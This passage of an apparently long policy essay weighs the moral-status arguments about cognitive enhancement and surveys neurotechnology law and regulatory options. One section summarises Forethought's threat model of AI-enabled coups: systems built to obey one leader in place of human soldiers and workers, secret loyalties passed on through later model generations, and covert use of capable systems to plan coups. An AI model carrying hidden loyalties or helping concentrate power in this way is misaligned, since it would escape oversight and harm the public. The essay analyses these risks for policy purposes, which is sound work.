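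A higher status would matter most when beings' interests conflicted. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that even persons are not absolutely protected, since it can be right to sacrifice a few of them in an extreme emergency. Agar's example is sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Beings of higher status might have stronger protection, which would make it easier to justify sacrificing ordinary people instead.

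Emergencies are rare, so Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, where sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. People already do painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If enhanced beings had their own diseases, ordinary humans might be ideal subjects for their research. Agar assumes that enhanced beings would treat everyone exactly as morality required, and he fears that it would require them to do such experiments on ordinary humans.

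Agar's conclusion depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice a person for other people's benefit. One explanation is that persons can reason and take responsibility. Ordinary people could still do both after someone else was enhanced, so they would keep their protection. Agar prefers the explanation that persons have the highest status of those involved, which they would lose once higher beings existed. He supports it with the monkeys and with the fact that people feed carrots to rabbits. But monkeys and carrots are not persons, so the first explanation fits these cases equally well. Only a case of sacrificing a person to benefit a being of higher status could decide between the two explanations, and no such case is known.

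Agar could answer that he doesn't need certainty. He compares enhancement to climate change, where a moderate chance of a terrible result is reason enough to act, and concludes that people should avoid creating such beings. That conclusion would rule out only enhancement radical enough to risk a change in moral status, which is far beyond any current implant. Buchanan continued to treat moral status as a threshold in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), a reply to another critic.

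Gray argues that radically enhanced people would have a lower moral status than everyone else, which is the opposite of Agar's conclusion. Gray bases status on vulnerability, and expects future implants to let people control their own moods and turn down pain. Such people would be harder to hurt, so they would need less protection. This may be a good reason to help an ordinary person before an enhanced one when both are in pain. It is a less convincing reason to give enhanced people a lower status in general, because they could lose as much as anyone else by being killed or imprisoned.

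Enhanced people could also claim a higher moral status that they don't have. Agar says ordinary people should defer to cognitively superior beings about moral status if those beings are sincere. But ordinary people might be unable to check the reasoning or the sincerity, and enhanced people would benefit from being believed. Many past rulers claimed to be superior on much weaker grounds.

Buchanan has a more practical worry, which Gray explains with a card game analogy. Bridge players may reasonably leave out people who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's game. Enhanced people might likewise redesign work and politics around abilities that others lack. They could sincerely accept that everyone has equal moral status and still exclude most people from important decisions, or make those decisions for them. This seems a likelier danger than medical experiments, because it could come about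 through many small changes that each looked efficient. Giving every adult a vote without testing their abilities provides some protection, as long as the elected government still makes the important decisions.

### Is enhancement needed to take power?

The biggest obstacle to an enhanced elite holding lasting power would be its dependence on other people. If an implant made each of 1,000 people ten times as productive, together they would do the work of 10,000. That could make them very rich, but 10,000 people are too few to grow a large country's food, run its power stations and police its streets, so the elite would still need millions of others to cooperate.

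AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's help without enhancing anyone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. Sufficiently advanced AI systems and robots could replace those people, and developers could build the machines to obey one person. A strike would then achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the coup.

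Forethought describes two other ways that AI could help someone seize power. The head of an AI company could have its systems build secret loyalties into the next generation, which would pass them on, eventually to systems used by a government or army. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks. They might not have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

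AI systems could far outnumber enhanced people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system that matched human experts, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The 1,000 enhanced people were equivalent to a workforce of 10,000. Even one million AI copies would be 100 times that, and they would not need sleep. AI could also act much sooner. A group whose income grew 3% a year faster than everyone else's would take about 23 years to double its relative income. In 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

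Forethought's scenario could fail too. It requires AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and two of its three routes require governments or armies to put that AI in important positions. Officers might insist on systems that refuse illegal orders, and several rival AI companies would be harder for one person to control than a single dominant one. But these obstacles would be at least as large for an enhanced elite that relied on AI to replace its workers and soldiers.

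Enhancement could still make such a coup somewhat more dangerous. A leader with a better memory and quicker judgement might supervise an AI workforce more closely, although a loyal AI system could do much of the supervising. Biological enhancement might also keep a dictator alive for longer, and many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died. But Forethought points out that AI systems could go on pursuing a leader's goals far into the future, so a dictatorship might outlast the dictator anyway. A direct link from the leader's brain to the AI would add little if people can make conscious decisions at only about ten bits per second. Most of the power would come from directing the AI, which a leader could do by speaking.

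Enhancement might instead help people resist a would-be dictator. Cleverer engineers and inspectors might find secret loyalties that others missed, and citizens with their own AI systems might be harder to deceive. But the enhancement would have to reach many independent people before the coup, and surgery is a slow way to reach them. Giving courts, legislatures and rival companies equally capable AI through ordinary computers could spread power much sooner.

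For the next decade or two, then, enhancement matters much less than control of advanced AI. It would matter more if AI progress stalled, or if governments halted it for decades as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Engineered genomes could then give some families an advantage that grew over generations. Those families would still depend on other people's work, so strikes, taxes and elections would still do much to limit their power. Governments would also have decades to make enhancement cheaper and get it to everyone else sooner.

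## What rules exist, and which would lower the danger?

Governments have written very few rules about enhancing healthy people. Most of the law on brain devices protects either patients' safety or the privacy of brain recordings. An implant could comply with all of it and still lead workers to keep enhancing themselves to compete with one another, or give a small group a lasting advantage.

### UNESCO's recommendation

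UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It deals with enhancement more directly than most laws do. According to *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, it recommends that governments prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, and any enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. It also recommends that they publish guidance on which other uses are acceptable and which need strict conditions. A UNESCO summary adds that nobody should use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children, and that workers must be free to opt out at any time.

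None of this is legally binding, and the most important wording is vague. For example, an employer who promotes the fastest worker, who has an implant, puts indirect pressure on the others to get one, but a government could hardly forbid employers to promote good workers. The Recommendation may still influence later laws, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics did in Europe.

### Chile and the Emotiv headset

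In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the amendment, took the US company Emotiv to court over a headset that records brain activity through the scalp. The Supreme Court ruled in August 2023 that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy by storing and commercialising his recordings, and ordered the company to delete them.

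The court also told Chile's public health authority to make sure the headset complied with the law. In 2024 the authority concluded that the headset was outside its ordinary jurisdiction because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use rather than diagnosis or treatment, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. A regulator whose powers depend on a product's medical purpose can therefore miss products that companies sell to healthy people. A bill with more detailed rules has passed the Senate, and a committee of the lower house was still hearing from experts in April 2026. For now, Chile protects the brain data of people who enhance themselves but has no clear rule on whether they may enhance themselves.

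### American states and the MIND Act

Six US states have passed privacy laws that cover neural data. Vermont became the fifth in 2026, after Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). Delaware followed in September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* reports that Delaware's law will apply from January 2027 to companies that handle the personal data of at least 10,000 residents, and to some smaller ones that sell data. Vermont's law takes effect in January 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

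Most of these laws require a company to get consent before using neural data, but their definitions leave gaps. According to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, Colorado's law covers data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people. A company that only studied its customers' moods might argue that the law did not apply. Connecticut's law covers only data from the central nervous system, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, so it would probably not cover data from a wristband that read nerve signals in the arm.

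Collins (2026) points out in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that Montana's definition of neurotechnology includes "mental augmentation", meaning the improvement of thinking or behaviour by recording or manipulating neural activity. But the law protects the data that neurotechnology produces and does not restrict the augmentation. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana were not meant to regulate AI that uses the data either.

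Vermont has also passed a law about what devices do to the brain itself. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and unauthorised changes to mental functions "critical to personality". The law does not define these terms or set penalties. Legislators have asked a state advisory council to propose definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027.

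No federal law specifically covers neural data. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices case by case, but the FDA regulates medical devices. The MIND Act, which Senator Chuck Schumer and two other Democrats introduced in September 2025, would have the FTC study neural data and recommend rules within a year. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, and will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first. A new version might do better, since Democrats won both houses in November and kept Schumer as their Senate leader, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But a bill of this kind would only produce a report, and Congress would have to pass another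 law to act on it.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of doing this. The Act was not designed for neurotechnology but could regulate it indirectly, according to UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026).

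EU device law also covers some products with no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. The maker has to show that the equipment is safe and works as intended. The list of such products does not mention brain implants, so it is less clear how the law would treat an implant sold purely for enhancement.

In September 2026, a group that advises the European Commission on ethics argued in Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that protecting individuals' data is not enough when devices, AI models and cloud services can work together to shape how people think. In Britain, brain data does not automatically get the extra protection that the law gives to the most sensitive personal data. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that the privacy regulator is preparing guidance.

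China approves implants as medical devices, as it did with NEO. Its advice to enhance healthy people only in moderation is not binding. Rules in force since December 2023 require outside experts to conduct a second ethics review of clinical research that uses implanted BCIs to treat neurological or psychiatric disease, and of the development of human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The second category could include some enhancements, but the review covers research, not sales.

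### What medical regulators leave out

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover enhancement of healthy people? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Nobody | Yes, as advice |
| Chile's constitution | The state, and companies through the courts | It protects users' data and mental integrity |
| US state privacy laws | Mostly companies | Privacy only |
| Vermont's neurological rights law | No clear duties for anyone | It recognises rights against manipulation, without penalties |
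| US device law | Makers of medical devices | Safety and effectiveness for the user |
| EU device law | Makers of devices | Safety and performance, for some stimulators |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Harmful manipulation only |
| China's ethics review rules | Researchers | Some research |

An enhancement implant would probably count as a medical device in the United States, because the legal definition includes products meant to affect the body's structure or function. The FDA would then weigh the probable benefit to users' health against the probable risk of injury or illness. It has approved breast implants for cosmetic use, so it could also approve an enhancement implant for healthy people if the risk were low enough.

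That process doesn't require anyone to consider what happens to people who don't have the device. When the FDA allowed growth hormone for healthy short children, the relevant questions were how much taller the treated children grew and whether the drug harmed them. The harm to the children they overtook did not count because those children were not patients.

Even a regulator who wanted to count such effects would struggle to find them in a clinical trial. In the earlier example, a memory implant is worth 40 to its first user and 10 to each user once everybody has one, and the surgery is equivalent to a loss of 20. A trial compares a few hundred users with people who lack the device, so it would measure something close to the first user's net gain of 20 but could not detect the net loss of 10 that each person would suffer if everyone had one.

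Medical regulators may be the wrong people to fix this. They are not experts on labour markets, and patients would suffer if regulators rejected a good treatment because it might make healthy people too competitive. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* recommends that EU law distinguish therapy from enhancement, which might let a different body judge enhancement. But the two uses often share the same hardware, and once a regulator approves a device for patients, doctors can often use it for purposes the regulator never assessed.

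The main proposals for filling the gap address different harms. Their merits also depend on whether an enhancement serves survival or status.

| Proposal | Main harm it addresses | Fit with survival | Fit with status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on some enhancements | Arms races | Poor | Good, if most people obey |
| Licensing | Misuse by a few people | Good, if only a few need it | Poor |
| Public provision | A lasting elite | Good | Poor |
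| Guaranteed support and removal | Abandoned users | Good | Good for users, but does not slow the race |
| Limits on writing to the brain | Manipulation | Mixed | Mixed |
| Safer neurotechnology first | Dangerous designs becoming standard | Good | Weak |

### Banning some enhancements

A ban could relieve parents and workers of the pressure to keep up with other people's enhancements, and implants are easier to ban than drugs because they require surgeons, software and repairs. The main drawback is that people would lose any benefit that doesn't depend on having an advantage over others, so banning an enhancement that protects everyone would be a serious mistake.

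Cheating is most tempting when almost everyone else obeys. If none of a person's rivals had the memory implant, getting one illegally would gain them 20 after the cost of surgery. If half of their rivals had one, it would gain them only 5. If the penalty were equivalent to a loss of 100, the authorities would have to catch more than one cheat in five to deter cheating in the first case, but only more than one in 20 in the second. Enforcement therefore has to stay strong even when a ban is working.

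People could also travel abroad for implants, as Phil Kennedy did when he went to Belize to have electrodes put in his brain, and a country that welcomed such patients could earn money from them. Governments at home could scan the heads of returning travellers, but few would want to. If doctors had to report illegal implants, people whose implants became infected might avoid hospitals. Black markets would be a bigger problem for devices that need no surgery. By 2012 hobbyists could buy kits online for running weak electric currents through their scalps. A government that feared a rival state might also exempt its own soldiers and scientists, which would allow the most dangerous competition, the one between states, to continue.

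A narrower law could ban employers from demanding enhancement. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would stop employers from making neurotechnology a condition of a job, pay or benefits, and from basing employment decisions on neural data. The bill would help workers whose employers insisted on an implant. But employers could still promote whoever finished the most work, which might favor workers who had bought implants.

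The case for a ban is strongest for brain implants in healthy children, who cannot give informed consent and can usually decide for themselves at 18. Parents also have a strong incentive to get implants for their children if other parents do, even if most would prefer that no one did. But if some implants work only when the brain learns to use them early, people who wait would lose the benefit, and waiting is impossible for genetic enhancement.

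### Licensing

A government could license the clinics and devices, with requirements such as encryption or long-term monitoring of users. It could also restrict the most powerful enhancements to people with suitable training and supervision, much as it does with flying an airliner. Restricting access would be useful if an enhancement made it easier to cause a catastrophe. If each user had a one in a million chance of misusing it that way, cutting users from a million to 10,000 would reduce the chance of at least one misuse from 63% to 1%.

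That calculation assumes that licence holders are no more dangerous than average, but people who want power would have more reason than most to apply. An examination is unlikely to identify the rare applicant who would abuse the enhancement, and someone who passed might change after receiving it. Licences could expire unless the holder passed another review. That review should include interviews with relatives, because patients with brain stimulators and their families sometimes disagree about how the patient has changed.

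Licensing suits an enhancement meant for survival if only a few people need it, such as one that helps researchers solve AI alignment. It works badly for enhancements people want for status, because the licence itself would become a way to get ahead. Officials would decide who became more capable, and could favour their allies.

### Public provision

Governments could instead pay for everyone to have an enhancement, as they do with many vaccines. This would shorten the wait for people who could not afford it, making a lasting elite less likely. In the earlier example with 3% faster income growth, cutting the wait from 20 years to five would shrink the lasting lead from 81% to 16%.

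At $50,000 each, implants for roughly 260 million American adults would cost $13 trillion, nearly two years of federal spending. The price would probably fall at that scale, but hospitals would still need decades to train enough surgeons and perform the operations. Employers and neighbours might also have less sympathy for people who refused a free implant, which would add to the pressure that UNESCO wants governments to prevent.

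It makes sense for a government to pay for everyone to have an enhancement when the benefit remains after everyone has it. With the memory implant, taxpayers would be funding a competition that left everyone worse off. A government would therefore need evidence that an enhancement's benefit would remain before offering it to everyone, and ordinary trials are not designed to provide that evidence.

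### Guaranteed support and the right to removal

What happened to Second Sight's users shows why people with implants need protection against losing support for them. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neuroprostheses. A law could require each company to pay into a repair fund and deposit its software and designs with a third party, which would release them if the company closed.

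If support cost $1,000 a year and an implant lasted 15 years, the maker would have to set aside about $15,000 per user, ignoring interest. That would add 30% to a $50,000 price. Patients would pay some of this, and small companies with useful treatments might never reach the market. The fund could also run out if one fault affected every user at once.

A right to removal would help users who regretted an implant or no longer trusted its maker. Vermont's new law recognises a person's right to change a decision about neurotechnology, but does not require anyone to pay for removal. Surgery cannot restore the brain exactly as it was, or give back a job that depended on the implant. Rita Leggett did not want to lose her device, so users also need some protection against forced removal.

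These guarantees are worth having whether people enhance themselves for survival or status. But they would not slow an arms race, and might speed it up by making implants safer to buy.

### Limits on writing to the brain

Consent offers little protection against a device that changes how its user decides. An earlier Vermont bill would have banned "consciousness bypass", which meant using neurotechnology to manipulate a person's brain activity without their conscious awareness. Companies could have faced penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to BillTrack50. The House-passed version of the state's neurological rights law, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), still defined the term, but the final law omits it.

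A complete ban on unnoticed stimulation would block useful medicine, because Parkinson's patients do not notice every pulse that controls their tremors. A better rule would allow stimulation for purposes the user had agreed to and ban it for any other, such as selling the user a product. To enforce that rule, investigators would need a reliable record of what the device had done and why, and the device company might be the only one able to produce it.

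Hardware limits offer stronger protection. An implant without a circuit for stimulating the brain cannot start stimulating it after a software update, whoever controls the company. But it also cannot restore sight or strengthen memory, so this limit would rule out the most promising kind of cognitive implant. Even with the limit, a company could read a user's reactions through the implant and use them to manipulate the user through a screen, and a dictatorship could order a different implant.

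### Funding safer neurotechnology first

Differential neurotechnology development means speeding up the most beneficial or risk-reducing brain technologies so they arrive before more dangerous ones. For example, funders could support implants that only read brain activity, encrypt their signals, and decode them on the user's own device instead of a company's server. If these designs became standard early, any company that later sold a less safe design would have to persuade customers to accept it.

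There may be time to adopt rules that lower the danger, because earlier implants took decades to go from first experiments to approval. Researchers first experimented with electrodes to restore hearing in 1957, and US regulators approved a cochlear implant in 1984. Surgeons tried early deep brain stimulators in the 1960s, but US regulators didn't approve one for tremor until 1997. Patents give individual companies considerable control over which devices reach the market. A charity that held the patents on a secure design could license it cheaply to manufacturers who agreed to keep its protections.

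The approach needs no treaty or ban, but people cannot always tell in advance which technology is safer. Better recording could help a paralysed person speak and also help a government test its officials' loyalty. A device that made people more empathetic could leave them too tolerant of someone who abused them. Money that made implants safer would also make them more attractive, which could start a competition for status sooner.

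Funders could reduce that last risk by choosing projects that would still help people if everyone used the results. Protecting memory against dementia would do so, while an implant that cut a gamer's reaction time by a few hundredths of a second would mostly help one player beat another.
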